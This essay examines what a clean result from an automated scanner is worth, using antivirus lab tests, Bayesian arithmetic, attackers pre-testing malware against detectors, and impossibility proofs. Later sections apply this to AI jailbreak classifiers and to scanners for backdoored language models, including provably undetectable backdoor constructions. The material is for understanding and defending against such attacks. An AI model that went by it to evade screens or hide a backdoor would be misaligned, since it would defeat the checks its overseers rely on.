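# How much a clean automated safety scan should reassure, judged by the antivirus record

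## What scanners look for and what a clean result means

Antivirus software searches computers for malicious programs (malware) and tries to stop or remove them. The first products appeared in the 1980s. By 1994, AV-TEST, a German testing institute, had 28,613 distinct malware samples in its database. Vhito, Suaboot and colleagues (2026), in *FDM*, cite the institute's count of more than 30 million new samples in the first half of 2026, including programs that are merely unwanted. No team of analysts could read that many files, so automated detectors do nearly all the sorting. AI companies now also rely on automated detectors to check the questions people ask a model, the answers it gives, and the files in which people share models.

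A clean result means the scanner reported nothing harmful. People often open an attachment, install a program or load a model because its scan was clean. How much a clean result should reassure them depends on what the scanner examined, how often it misses harmful items, and whether the person who made the item could test it against the scanner beforehand.

### How an antivirus product examines a file

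On-access scanning starts automatically when a file arrives or someone opens it, while on-demand scanning starts when the user asks for it. The oldest method looks for signatures, which are stored patterns taken from known malware. Vhito and colleagues describe how a vendor makes one. Analysts first check whether anyone has already reported the suspicious program. If not, they take it apart and run it in isolation, then write a pattern that identifies it. They test that the pattern matches this program and not harmless ones, and return to the analysis if it fails. The vendor sends the signature to customers in an update only after it passes.

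Signatures are quick to check and raise few false alarms, but a signature can't exist until somebody has found the malware or a close relative of it. NIST, the US standards agency, says in its 2013 *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops* that antivirus software is highly effective against known malware and much less effective against malware that attackers tailor to particular victims.

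To catch malware that has no signature yet, products also use heuristics, which are rules of thumb about what malware tends to look like, such as an odd file layout or a run of instructions that legitimate programs rarely contain. Microsoft says the heuristic rules in its Defender Antivirus look for similarities to known malicious files, which lets them catch modified versions of old threats. Machine-learned classifiers do a similar job without hand-written rules. Developers train them on files already known to be malicious or harmless, using thousands and sometimes hundreds of thousands of features, according to Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017). Many of these classifiers return a probability that the file is malware. All of these checks can run on a file on disk before anyone opens it.

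The product can also check the file's reputation on the vendor's servers. It sends a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents, or the web address the file came from, and the servers return any information the vendor already has. The servers also run classifiers that need more computing power. According to *Malware Protection Test* (2026), by the independent testing laboratory AV-Comparatives, keeping part of the detector on the servers means that malware authors cannot adapt as quickly, because they do not have the detection rules.

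The remaining methods examine the program as it runs. An emulator executes its instructions inside a simulated computer. A sandbox is an isolated machine where the vendor lets a suspicious file run freely and records the changes it makes. If the user opens the file on a real computer, behaviour monitoring watches the running program and blocks it when its actions fit a pattern typical of malware. Microsoft orders these layers by speed, applying the fast checks to everything and the slow ones only to what the fast checks could not classify.

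Much of the later machinery exists because of packers, tools that compress or encrypt a program and restore it when it runs. *Beyond the Wrapper* (2026) explains that honest developers pack their software to make it smaller and protect its code from copying, while malware authors do it to conceal what a program contains. According to *Packed Malware Detection Using Grayscale Binary-to-Image Representations* (2025), a packed file holds the scrambled original and a small piece of code, the stub, that rebuilds the original in memory and runs it. The bytes that a signature describes no longer appear in the file on disk, so a scanner that compares stored patterns with the unopened file has nothing to match. Emulation helps because the program must unpack itself to run. Flagging every packed file would also help, but it would flag a lot of honest software.

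### Passing the scan and getting past the product

Malware that passes a scan may still do no damage, because the antivirus product may stop it once it runs. AV-Comparatives therefore has each product scan the malware samples, with and without an internet connection, and then runs the samples that the scans missed. It counts a miss only if the product also fails to prevent or reverse all of the sample's changes within a set time. In March 2026, the twenty products flagged an average of 96.8% of samples in the online scan and protected the computer against 99.79%.

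Which of those figures matters depends on what the person is doing. Someone who runs a program on a computer with a full antivirus product is protected by every layer. Someone who checks a file before forwarding it to a colleague gets only the scan, as does a website that scans uploads before passing them to strangers.

VirusTotal runs a submitted file through dozens of antivirus engines and shows each engine's verdict. Virus Bulletin's *Low VirusTotal detection rates for new malware, do they matter?* (2015) disputes security researchers' frequent claim that antivirus does not work because few engines there flag new malware. The engines on the site are command-line versions, which most people never use. A mail filter also considers who sent a message and may block it for that reason alone. The engines usually receive the malware's packed outer layer, but protection depends on whether the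 malicious part inside ever gets to act. However, vendors often tune their engines specially for the site, for example with stronger heuristics, so VirusTotal warns that an engine there may flag a file that the commercial product passes.

These are good reasons not to read a VirusTotal count as a product's failure rate, but they don't make a clean VirusTotal page proof that a file is safe. VirusTotal's *Reports*, the documentation for its results pages, defines the label "Undetected" as meaning only that the engine "does not detect the file as malicious". Two other labels cover file types the engine cannot process and scans that ran out of time. The engine reached no verdict in either case, but a reader who counts only detections will count both as clean.

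### Four rates and a threshold

Suppose that 10,000 files arrive at a scanner and 100 of them are malware. The counts below are invented, to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

The detection rate, or sensitivity, is the share of harmful items that the scanner flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of harmful items that it passes. This always equals one minus the detection rate, so here it is 10%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that the scanner flags, here 99 out of 9,900, or 1%. The base rate is the share of harmful items among everything scanned, here 100 out of 10,000, which is also 1%.

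The base rate depends on which files are scanned, so the same scanner will face a different one on a company's mail server than on a site where people upload files they already distrust. In the table, more than half of the flagged files are harmless even though the false-alarm rate is only 1%, because harmless files so outnumber harmful ones. Someone with a clean result wants to know the chance that the file is harmful anyway, which depends on both the base rate and the miss rate.

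A vendor can lower the miss rate without improving the detector. A classifier gives each file a score, and the product raises an alarm when the score is above a chosen threshold. A threshold low enough to flag every file would miss no malware, but it would make the scanner useless. If the vendor in the example lowers the threshold less drastically, the scanner might flag 97 of the 100 harmful files. Some harmless files also score above the new threshold, so the false alarm rate rises too, perhaps to 5%, or 495 files. The scanner now catches seven more harmful files and blocks 396 more harmless ones.

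Microsoft's account of the Bad Rabbit outbreak shows the trade-off between blocking malware and avoiding false alarms. Bad Rabbit was ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment. At 11:17 on the morning of October 24, 2017, a user in St. Petersburg downloaded it, believing it was a Flash update. Defender flagged the file as suspicious, held it and sent it to Microsoft's servers, where within seconds a classifier gave an 81.6% probability that it was malware. Microsoft had set the default threshold for blocking at 90% to avoid false alarms, so Defender let the file run. Eight more customers fell victim while a sandbox recorded what the program did. Using that record, a second classifier gave a probability of 90.7%, and at 11:31 Defender blocked the file for the tenth customer to encounter it.

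So the detector had recognised the malware, and the first nine victims still got no protection. Microsoft notes that a more aggressive setting could have saved the first of them. But whether 90% was the wrong threshold depends on how many harmless programs score between 81% and 90%, a figure Microsoft's account doesn't include. Administrators can choose the setting themselves. Microsoft's *Specify the cloud protection level* lists settings up to "zero tolerance", which blocks every program Microsoft does not know. Microsoft warns that the higher levels produce more false positives. A product can reach a high detection rate more easily if it raises alarms freely, so a miss rate is of little use without the false-alarm rate. This is why AV-Comparatives prints false alarms beside its protection rates.

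### Screens for AI systems

The same four rates apply to the screens that developers now put around AI models. Some of these screens filter a model's inputs and outputs, mainly to stop jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give help its developers trained it or set it up to refuse. A universal jailbreak works across most or all of a set of forbidden requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes a pair of classifiers, one for the user's messages and one for the model's replies. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples that it generated from a written list of allowed and forbidden content. A false alarm here is a refusal to answer a harmless question. The later design in Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* has layers much like Defender's. A check on the model's internal activity, which takes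 little compute, covers all traffic, and a stronger classifier examines only the exchanges that look suspicious.

Other screens search the model itself for a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, such as a certain phrase in the user's message. The backdoor lies in the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so an ordinary malware scanner has no malicious code to find. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner that tries to reconstruct likely triggers from the model and ranks the candidates. Microsoft reports that the scanner works best on backdoors with one fixed response and may miss other types, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

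Scanners for model files are closer to traditional antivirus. Hugging Face, a site where people share models, explains in *Third-party scanner* that some model file formats allow code to run as soon as someone loads the file. The site runs every file through a malware scanner whenever the owner uploads a change, and VirusTotal (2025) announced that its results would appear there as well. Hugging Face marks files with badges, and according to its *Malware Scanning*, a file with no badge may be waiting to be scanned or may have hit an error during the scan. JFrog, which supplies one of the outside scanners, reports in *Detecting Malicious AI Models* that some models Hugging Face marks as dangerous are harmless, and that some malicious ones aren't marked. Similar scanners check AI agent add-ons, which are packages of instructions and code that let a model carry out new tasks with software tools.

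### When the maker can run the scan first

The 90% detection rate in the table assumed that the malware's writers did not know how the scanner would respond. Suppose instead that the attackers who wrote the 100 programs had the same scanner, tested their files against it before release, and released only those that passed. This is called pre-testing. If the scanner has not changed by the time those files arrive, every one of them gets a clean result, and the detection rate on them is zero. Yet the scanner's signatures and threshold are the same as before, and repeating the original test on the original files would still give 90%.

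Real attackers usually face more obstacles than this. The vendor may send out an update between the attacker's test and the victim's scan, part of the detector may run on servers the attacker cannot copy, and behaviour monitoring may stop a program that passed every scan. Antivirus vendors, testers and police have been gathering evidence for decades on how much these obstacles help. AI screens are much newer, and anyone can test an item against some of them. What can we conclude from "nothing found" if the item's maker could run the same scan first?

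## The probability that a clean item is harmful

The chance that a clean file is harmful depends on the base rate p, the detection rate s and the false-alarm rate f. A file can get a clean result in two ways. Either it is harmful and the scanner misses it, as happens with a share p(1 − s) of all files, or it is harmless and the scanner rightly passes it, as happens with a share (1 − p)(1 − f). Dividing the missed harmful files by all the clean ones gives

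P(harmful | clean) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The probability that a clean item is harmful can be calculated with Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence. Suppose the base rate is 1%, the detection rate 97% (close to the average in AV-Comparatives' online scan) and the false-alarm rate 0.1%. Of a million files, 10,000 are harmful and 990,000 harmless. The scanner misses 300 of the harmful files and passes 989,010 of the harmless ones, so about 1 clean file in 3,300 is harmful, compared with 1 file in 100 before the scan.

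A clean result from the same scanner is less reassuring where more of the files are harmful. On a site where people upload files they already distrust, the base rate might be 20%, and then about 1 clean file in 134 would be harmful. In both places, a clean result multiplies the odds (the number of harmful files per harmless one) by (1 − s)/(1 − f), which is about 0.03, but the odds on the second site were 25 times as high before the scan.

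The false-alarm rate hardly affects the chance that a clean file is harmful. If it rose from 0.1% to 5%, that chance would go from 1 in 3,300 to about 1 in 3,100. If the detection rate instead fell from 97% to 90%, the chance would more than triple, to 1 in 990.

When a scan raises an alarm, by contrast, the false-alarm rate matters much more than the detection rate, at least when the base rate is very low. *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) works through the case of Smith's newborn daughter, the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affects 1 baby in 250,000. If the test never raised false alarms, she would certainly have had it. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 13,000, the chance drops to 4.9%. Lowering the detection rate from 100% to 90% reduces that only to 4.5%. So a vendor's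 low false-alarm rate is a reason to believe the scanner's alarms, but someone with a clean result needs to know how often the scanner misses harmful items.

### Adding attackers who test first

The calculation so far assumes that the scanner misses 3% of harmful files, regardless of who wrote them. Now let a share q of the harmful files come from attackers who pre-test their files against the scanner. Criminals have bought and sold such testing as a service, so q is above zero in practice. If the scanner has not changed since the test, it flags none of these files and a share s of the others, so its detection rate across all harmful files falls to s(1 − q).

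With the same base rate and false-alarm rate as before, the results are:

| Share of harmful files pre-tested (q) | Detection rate on all harmful files | Harmful files passed, per million scanned | Chance that a clean file is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | 300 | about 1 in 3,300 |
| 10% | 87.3% | 1,270 | about 1 in 780 |
| 50% | 48.5% | 5,150 | about 1 in 190 |
| 100% | 0% | 10,000 | about 1 in 100 |

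If every attacker pre-tests, a file that scans clean is as likely to be harmful as it was before the scan. But pre-testing just over 3% of harmful files would double the number of misses. When attackers pre-test 10%, those files make up 1,000 of the 1,270 harmful files that get through.

A better scanner makes a clean result only slightly safer when attackers pre-test some of their malware. Suppose the vendor raises the detection rate on ordinary malware from 97% to 99.9%. Without pre-testing, the chance that a clean file is harmful falls from 1 in 3,300 to about 1 in 99,000. With 10% pre-tested, it falls only from 1 in 780 to about 1 in 980, because the scanner still misses the 1,000 files that attackers had already checked. In that case, comparing the two scanners by their scores on ordinary malware greatly overstates the difference between their clean results.

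### Attackers who give up and scanners that change

The model's result depends on holding the base rate fixed at 1%. Suppose instead that attackers write 10,000 harmful programs, pre-test half of them and discard those that fail. They keep 150 of the 5,000 they test, and the scanner passes another 150 of the 5,000 they don't test. That makes 300 harmful files with clean results, the same number as without pre-testing, because the attackers discarded only programs the scanner would have caught. Pre-testing adds to the danger when attackers rework their failures or write new programs until they have as many to release as before.

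Some attackers will decide that pre-testing isn't worth the extra work. Suppose this eliminates 70% of the harmful files in the worst row of the table, where every attacker pre-tests. Only 3,000 harmful files now arrive, and all of them pass. The scanner has removed 70% of the threat, which benefits even people who never scan anything. But about 1 file in 330 is harmful both before the scan and after a clean result. A scanner can therefore deter attackers even when its clean results give almost no information about any particular file.

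Switching that scanner off would be a mistake, since the attackers who gave up might return. But if the base rate already reflects the deterrence, lowering the risk again because the scan was clean would wrongly count the deterrence twice.

To get past a screen, attackers may have to do less damage. *Cure of Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) discusses a monitor that raises an alarm when dangerous requests become too frequent. An attacker who knows the threshold can keep a virus below it, but the threshold might still be low enough to slow the virus without interfering with legitimate programs.

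Pre-testing can also be imperfect. If the victim's scanner flags a share r of the pre-tested files, its overall detection rate is s(1 − q) + rq. With half of the harmful files pre-tested and r at 30%, about 1 in 270 files that scan clean is harmful, compared with 1 in 190 if the attackers' tests are perfect. If r is as high as s, the attackers gain nothing by testing. The value of r depends on how closely the attackers' copy of the detector matches the one their victims use, so it can't be derived from a formula.

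The scanner may also be updated after the attacker's last test, and an attacker can't test a file against an update that doesn't exist yet. Rescanning a file with the same version and settings will normally give the same result, but rescanning after an update can catch files that passed the first time. Suppose half of the harmful files were pre-tested, and a week later an update lets the scanner flag 60% of the harmful files it had passed. A rescan then finds 3,090 of the 5,150 missed files and leaves 2,060. A file with two clean results has about a 1 in 480 chance of being harmful, down from 1 in 190 after the first scan. The rescan doesn't help someone who opened the file on the day it arrived, but it is more useful for a file that people will keep downloading for months, such as a shared AI model.

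### When a test finds no misses at all

All of these calculations need a detection rate. Suppose a tester runs 300 malicious files through a scanner, which flags every one. Using a detection rate of 100% would make the chance that a clean file is harmful exactly zero, but a test of 300 files can't establish that.

Doctors have the same difficulty with a treatment that has not yet harmed anyone. Hanley and Lippman-Hand addressed it with the "rule of three" in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). If none of n patients has suffered a particular harm, one can be 95% confident that its probability is at most about 3/n.

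Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explain where the 3 comes from. Let m be the true probability of the event, or for a scanner the true miss rate. The chance of getting through one trial without it is 1 − m, and the chance of getting through n independent trials is (1 − m)^n. The larger m is, the more surprising a clean record becomes. The upper bound is the value of m at which a record this clean would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

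(1 − m)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − m) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When m is small, ln(1 − m) is close to −m, so m is about 3/n. The approximation is close even at n = 20, where it gives 15% and the exact answer is 14%.

For the tester with 300 flagged files, the miss rate could still be as high as 1%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would require about 3,000 files with no misses.

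Hanley and Lippman-Hand's example is a contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients to make scans clearer. The old agent caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. In a report on a new agent, none of the 167 patients reacted, but the upper bound on its risk is still 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old agent. About 2,000 patients would have to go without a reaction before the bound fell to the old agent's level. Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from damage to a major blood vessel. The upper bound ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, depending on the series.

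The best estimate of a risk can be far below its upper bound. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) reexamined the contrast agent, assuming that the new one was probably about as risky as the old. After 167 patients without a reaction, they estimated its risk at 0.022%, with a 95% upper limit of 0.11%. Both figures are far below 1.8%, but trusting them requires good grounds for the starting assumption.

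They also warn that a cautious-looking bound can mislead when it is used in another calculation. In the newborn's case, using the rule of three for the false-alarm rate puts the chance that she was ill at 1.8%, while their best estimate of that rate gives 5.3%. The "conservative" figure made the illness look less likely. Clean scans don't have this particular problem. A higher miss rate always makes a clean file more likely to be harmful, so using the upper bound on that rate errs towards caution.

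### Cases unlike the ones tested

The derivation raised 1 − m to the power n, which is valid only if the trials are independent and each has the same probability of a miss. The bound then applies only to future cases from the same source as the tested ones.

Testers can violate independence without noticing. Suppose the 3,000 files in a test all belong to five families of malware, and the scanner either recognises a whole family or misses it entirely. The tester has in effect run five trials. With n = 5, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 45% on the share of families missed, whereas counting each file as a separate trial would give an upper bound of 0.1% on the miss rate.

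Pre-testing breaks the other condition. Suppose a scanner flags all 3,000 files in a well-chosen sample of last month's malware. The tester could correctly report an upper bound of 0.1% on the scanner's miss rate for malware like that. But if attackers pre-test half of next month's files and release them only after the scanner fails to flag them, it will miss at least half of that month's malware. The 0.1% bound doesn't apply to the new files because, unlike the tested sample, many of them were chosen for evading the scanner.

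The rule of three therefore suits a fixed test, in which the cases do not depend on how the detector responds. In an adaptive test, the tester may revise cases after seeing the response, as a determined attacker would, so the attempts are not independent. If one team tries 3,000 times to get past a jailbreak filter and fails every time, that is evidence that the filter is hard to beat. But the next team could have more than a 0.1% chance per attempt, because it may have better ideas or more time.

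People also meet a zero of another kind when they scan a collection of unknown files and the scanner flags none. If a company scans 3,000 independently chosen models from a large collection without an alarm, the rule of three puts an upper bound of 0.1% on the share of models that the scanner would flag. To get a bound on the share that is harmful, the company has to divide by the detection rate:

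p ≤ 3 / [n × s(1 − q)], approximately

With a 97% detection rate and no pre-testing, the upper bound on the share of models that are harmful stays close to 0.1%. If attackers pre-tested half of the harmful models, the bound rises to 0.21%. If they pre-tested all of them, the scan would detect none, and the 3,000 clean results would place no limit on the share that are harmful.

### Cohen's proof that no detector is perfect

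A scanner with a miss rate of zero would make pre-testing pointless, but Cohen proved in 1984 that no program can identify every virus without ever making a mistake. He published the theoretical results, together with experiments, in the journal article *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987).

Cohen defines a virus as a program that infects other programs by inserting a copy of itself, possibly altered. Suppose a detector, D, could correctly label any program as "virus" or "not a virus". Cohen imagines a program that runs D on itself, then infects other programs if D labels it "not a virus" and infects nothing if D labels it "virus". Either label is wrong, so no detector can always be right. The proof resembles Alan Turing's earlier one that no program can always determine whether another program will eventually stop.

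Cohen's imaginary program is an extreme case of pre-testing, since it runs the detector before it acts. Cohen uses a similar argument to show that no program can always determine whether two programs are versions of the same virus.

Watching what programs do instead of reading their code doesn't help either. A virus uses the same computer services as legitimate programs, so someone must still define which uses are illegitimate. For example, a compiler, which turns a programmer's code into a working program, may compile a new version of itself, and that makes it a virus under Cohen's definition.

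The proof rules out only a detector that is right about every possible program. It allows a scanner that flags everything, or one that errs only on programs so odd that nobody writes them. Cohen points out that every virus can be detected by some scheme, although no scheme can detect them all, and suggests that people might accept both false alarms and misses in exchange for catching many viruses. Antivirus vendors have made that trade ever since. *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) likewise treats the impossibility as a reason to redefine the problem and look for methods that work well in practice.

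### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Machine-learning models also have an impossibility result. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) examine what a dishonest company could hide in a model it trains for a client. In their example, a bank pays such a company for a model that approves or refuses loans. The model does well on all the bank's test cases, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making a tiny change to it.

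How well the company can hide the backdoor depends on what the bank can inspect. If the bank can only submit applications and read the decisions, the company can hide a backdoor in any model. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography relies on them. No efficient test could find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ, where "efficient" means that the time required grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. A bank that could read the model's weights might notice that something had been added, because this construction does not disguise the addition, but it still could not find an input that triggers the backdoor.

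A stronger theorem covers a bank that has the weights, the network's design and all the training data. It shows that, for certain simple networks, no efficient test can tell backdoored models from honest ones better than by guessing. The theorem assumes that a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors is hard. The solver must tell purely random data from data with a faint, noisy, repeating pattern along a secret direction. This problem is at least as hard as finding fairly short vectors in arbitrary integer lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. An efficient, reliable test for these backdoors would therefore also solve a lattice problem that cryptographers believe is intractable.

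The 2026 results do not overturn that assumption. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the new attacks, including those that use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (a conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve), apply to lattices with special algebraic structure. The assessment also states that Anthropic reported no better attack on mainstream systems built on unstructured lattices.

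The theorem's other conditions are more restrictive. It applies to networks with a single hidden layer, whose first set of weights is random and stays as it was at the start. Developers usually begin with random weights and then adjust them in training. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and leave open whether a backdoor of this kind would survive such adjustment. (The backdoor that works against a bank without access to the weights does survive it.)

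A client can also defend against a backdoor without detecting it. The dishonest company tampers only with the random numbers it uses in training, so a client could prevent this kind of backdoor by supplying those numbers and verifying that the company used them and otherwise trained as agreed. Such verification currently takes much more computation than the training itself, and it doesn't help a client who relies on the company's expertise to decide how to train the model. The client can also run the model on several copies of each input, each with random noise added, and average the results. This can neutralise a backdoor, provided the client knows roughly how large a change to the input the backdoor needs and the noise doesn't ruin the model's ordinary answers.

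Most research on backdoors in language models studies a different method, slipping bad examples into the training data, against which the defender is better placed. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can convey the trigger rule to the model only through the labels on training examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and learn any rule the model could learn from them, and the attacker can't install a rule that is too hard to learn. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no working backdoor that the defender could not reconstruct.

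That is less comforting for someone whose model has just passed a scan. Kaneko's defender already has examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, perhaps from an investigation after an incident. The result concerns how to work out the rule from those examples and doesn't address whether a scanner would notice the backdoor in the first place.

### Why the proofs don't settle the miss rate

A scanner's miss rate is the share of harmful items it fails to flag, counting only items that people actually make and that reach the scanner. Cohen's proof shows that every scanner will err on some conceivable program, but it would hold whether a scanner missed 30% of this year's malware or 0.01%. The backdoor theorem also doesn't show how many dishonest developers would use the construction it describes, or could make it work in a large language model.

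Suppose a share u of all backdoored models were undetectable in this sense. A scanner would flag those models no more often than honest ones, so a scanner with few false alarms would almost never flag them. Its overall detection rate would be about s(1 − u), the same expression as for pre-testing with u in place of q. If u were 10%, improving the scanner's performance on ordinary backdoors would help as little as it did when attackers pre-tested 10% of their files. Waiting for an update and scanning again can catch a pre-tested file, but it wouldn't help with these models, which would keep passing every efficient scan for as long as the lattice problem stays hard.

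## Laboratory tests of antivirus products

To estimate a scanner's miss rate, testers have to give it a collection of malware and count the files it misses. AV-Comparatives, a laboratory in Innsbruck, Austria, does this regularly for consumer products. In March 2026 it installed 20 of them on fully updated Windows 11 computers, kept the default settings, let each product update itself, and tested them all on the same 10,000 malware samples.

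### Ten thousand common samples

On average, the online scan detected 96.8% of the samples and gave the other 320 or so a clean result. Once those samples ran, the average product stopped all but about 21 of them. So the scan alone missed about 15 times as many samples as the whole product.

The averages hide large differences. Here are five of the products, with the scan figures rounded:

| Product | Samples missed by the online scan | Samples missed even after running | False alarms |
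|---|---|---|---|
| Malwarebytes | 170 | 41 | 23 |
| Kaspersky | 220 | 3 | 2 |
| ESET | 330 | 7 | 16 |
| Trend Micro | 660 | 91 | 8 |
| Panda | 1,180 | 83 | 54 |
| Average of all 20 | 320 | 21 | 14 |

A product's scan is a poor guide to how well it protects a computer. Malwarebytes missed fewer samples than Kaspersky in the scan, but 41 samples got past Malwarebytes altogether and only 3 got past Kaspersky. Virus Bulletin's grades cover only scanning, and its *VB100 FAQs* also warns that a product that detects 87.34% of files may protect a computer just as well as a higher scorer, because it has other layers of protection.

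Protection rates ranged from 99.09% for Trend Micro to 99.98% for F-Secure and TotalAV. The products missed an average of 21 samples each, but none was close to that average. Fourteen missed between 2 and 9 samples each, and the other six missed between 41 and 91. Those six account for 347 of the 415 total misses.

A scan also depends on the vendor's servers. Without an internet connection, the average scan missed about 880 samples, compared with 320 online. McAfee's detection rate fell from 99.2% to 86.1%, and Panda's from 88.2% to 56.1%. AV-Comparatives warns that a computer can be online while the vendor's service is unreachable, so a user could get a clean result from the weaker scan without realising it. A few products may flag certain threats only when offline, possibly because they use more aggressive heuristics when they can't check a file with the servers.

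The laboratory also ran each product on a collection of harmless files. It published the number of false alarms but not the size of the collection, so readers can't convert the average of 14 false alarms into a rate. The counts are still useful for comparing products, and they show that a product can detect well without raising many false alarms. Kaspersky had the fewest false alarms and detected more than the average, while Panda had the most false alarms and the lowest online detection rate.

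Several of the 20 products share a detection engine. G Data, Total Defense and VIPRE use Bitdefender's; F-Secure, Fortect and TotalAV use Avira's; and AVG and Norton use Avast's. The 20 products therefore use 13 engines, and counting each engine once raises the average miss rate from 3.2% to about 4%. A second clean result may add very little if both products use the same engine.

### Which malware the score covers

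A detection rate applies to files like those in the test, so it matters how the laboratory, AV-Comparatives, chose its 10,000 samples. It started from telemetry, the reports security software sends back about what it finds on users' computers, and looked for recent malware that was threatening many people. In *Sample quality for the Malware Protection Test*, the laboratory says it concentrates on current malware and avoids "exotic or extinct samples". It also leaves out programs that are merely unwanted, because people disagree about which of those are malicious.

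The laboratory then grouped variants of the same malware so that no single program would dominate the set. Grouping reduces the effect on the score when a scanner recognises or misses a whole family at once. But it also means the score isn't the share of malicious files a typical user's product would catch, because a family that infects a million computers might count for little more than one that infects a thousand.

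The set was slightly larger until AV-Comparatives cut it to 10,000 samples by removing some that every product had caught, starting with the oldest. This makes the products look slightly worse. If there were originally 11,000 samples, for example, 320 misses would be 2.9% of the original set but 3.2% of the reduced one.

The test's timing probably makes the products look better. The laboratory stopped collecting samples at the beginning of February and ran the test at the beginning of March, so vendors had about a month to find each sample and write a signature for it. They don't have that time when someone scans an attachment on the morning criminals first send it out.

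The laboratory can also include only samples that somebody has already recognised as malware. A product's score therefore doesn't drop when it misses malware that no analyst has noticed, or a program that an attacker wrote for a single company and sent only there. The 96.8% measures how well scanners find common, known malware about a month after it appeared. Most people who receive malware probably receive something common, so the figure is useful to them, but it is weak evidence about a file made for a particular victim.

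With 10,000 samples, chance has little effect on the results. For two misses, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 0.06%, provided that future malware resembles the sample. Whether it does is a much bigger source of uncertainty than chance. *AV Testing Exposed*, an older critique on the website of the antivirus vendor ESET, complains that testers use unrepresentative samples and ignore likely errors of whole percentage points, which are large enough to reverse a ranking. Such errors would be much larger than the differences between most of the products in the March test.

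The same critique accuses vendors of tuning their products to look good in tests instead of on customers' computers. Testing consumer products at their default settings makes this harder, since a vendor that makes its defaults more aggressive also has to accept more false alarms. AV-Comparatives lets vendors enter its public tests for free, but may charge them for advice after the test and for the right to display its logos. This financial relationship is a reason to want results from other laboratories too, although AV-Comparatives does publish unflattering figures about its customers.

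### Live threats from the web

The Real-World Protection Test avoids the month's delay by using malicious web addresses that are still active. The testers visit each address on a protected computer and check whether the threat changes the system. According to AV-Comparatives' *Real-World Protection Test Methodology*, any part of the product may stop the threat, and how it does so is secondary.

AV-Comparatives' *Factsheet Real-World Protection Test February-March 2026* (2026) explains that the testers examine tens of thousands of addresses a year and discard many because they are duplicates, are harmless or borderline, or disappear during the test. The testers also lose many attacks that exploit old software flaws, because the test computers have the latest updates. The results therefore apply to users who keep their software up to date, and anyone who doesn't will face attacks that the test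 left out. Since the start of 2026 the laboratory has kept 100 cases a month, again by removing the oldest cases that every product caught.

AV-Comparatives tested 20 products from February to May 2026 and gave seven of them its highest award, according to its *Real-World Threats Demand Real Results* (2026). Users of the MalwareTips forum, in *AV-Comparatives Real-World Protection Test February-May 2026* (2026), quote scores of 99% for Microsoft and 98.5% for ESET across 400 cases, which means four misses and six respectively. That difference is too small to rank the two products, because four misses in 400 are consistent with a true miss rate of 0.3% to 2.5%, and six misses with a rate of 0.6% to 3.2%.

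Even if a product blocked all 400 cases in a test, the rule of three would put the upper bound on its miss rate at 0.75%. AV-Comparatives warns that a product with a 100% score will not always protect against every threat on the web. The score means only that the product blocked "100% of the widespread malicious samples used in a test".

Business products get similar scores. AV-Comparatives' *Independent testing shows which business security products actually hold up* (2026) covers 16 of them, tested between March and June. The best three blocked 99.8% of 400 live cases, missing one each. In a separate malware test, Elastic's product detected all 1,000 samples, which puts an upper bound of 0.3% on its miss rate. Fifteen of the 16 products earned the laboratory's approval, which requires at least 90% in each of these tests, few false alarms and acceptable speed. Approval alone therefore doesn't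 show a buyer whether a product misses 1 threat in 400 or 1 in 10.

The Real-World test resembles ordinary web browsing more closely than the Malware Protection Test does, though studies of computers in everyday use have found lower protection than laboratory tests have. But the test can't provide a miss rate for a clean scan, because a product that blocks a malicious file's web address gets credit for stopping the threat even if its scanner never examines the file. Blocking the address doesn't protect a colleague who receives the same file on a USB stick.

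### Altered tools and purpose-built attacks

Attackers who choose their victims individually have more reason to make new tools. AV-Comparatives' *APT Detection Coverage Test 2026* (2026) examines how well consumer products detect the known tools of such groups, which security researchers call advanced persistent threats. The products protected well against these tools, especially once the tools ran. But some products detected fewer samples after the testers made small changes that left the malicious behaviour intact. A high score on known tools can therefore overstate how well a scanner will detect new versions of them.

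For AV-Comparatives' *Advanced Threat Protection Test 2025 (Enterprise)* (2025), testers built 15 targeted attacks and ran them by hand against each of six business products that autumn. An attack succeeded if it gave the testers stable remote control of the computer. Products from Bitdefender, CrowdStrike and ESET blocked all 15 attacks, those from Avast and Kaspersky blocked 13, and NetSecurity's blocked 9. Together they stopped 80 of 90 cases, or 89%. The laboratory also checked whether any product did so by blocking harmless email attachments or scripts as well, and none did.

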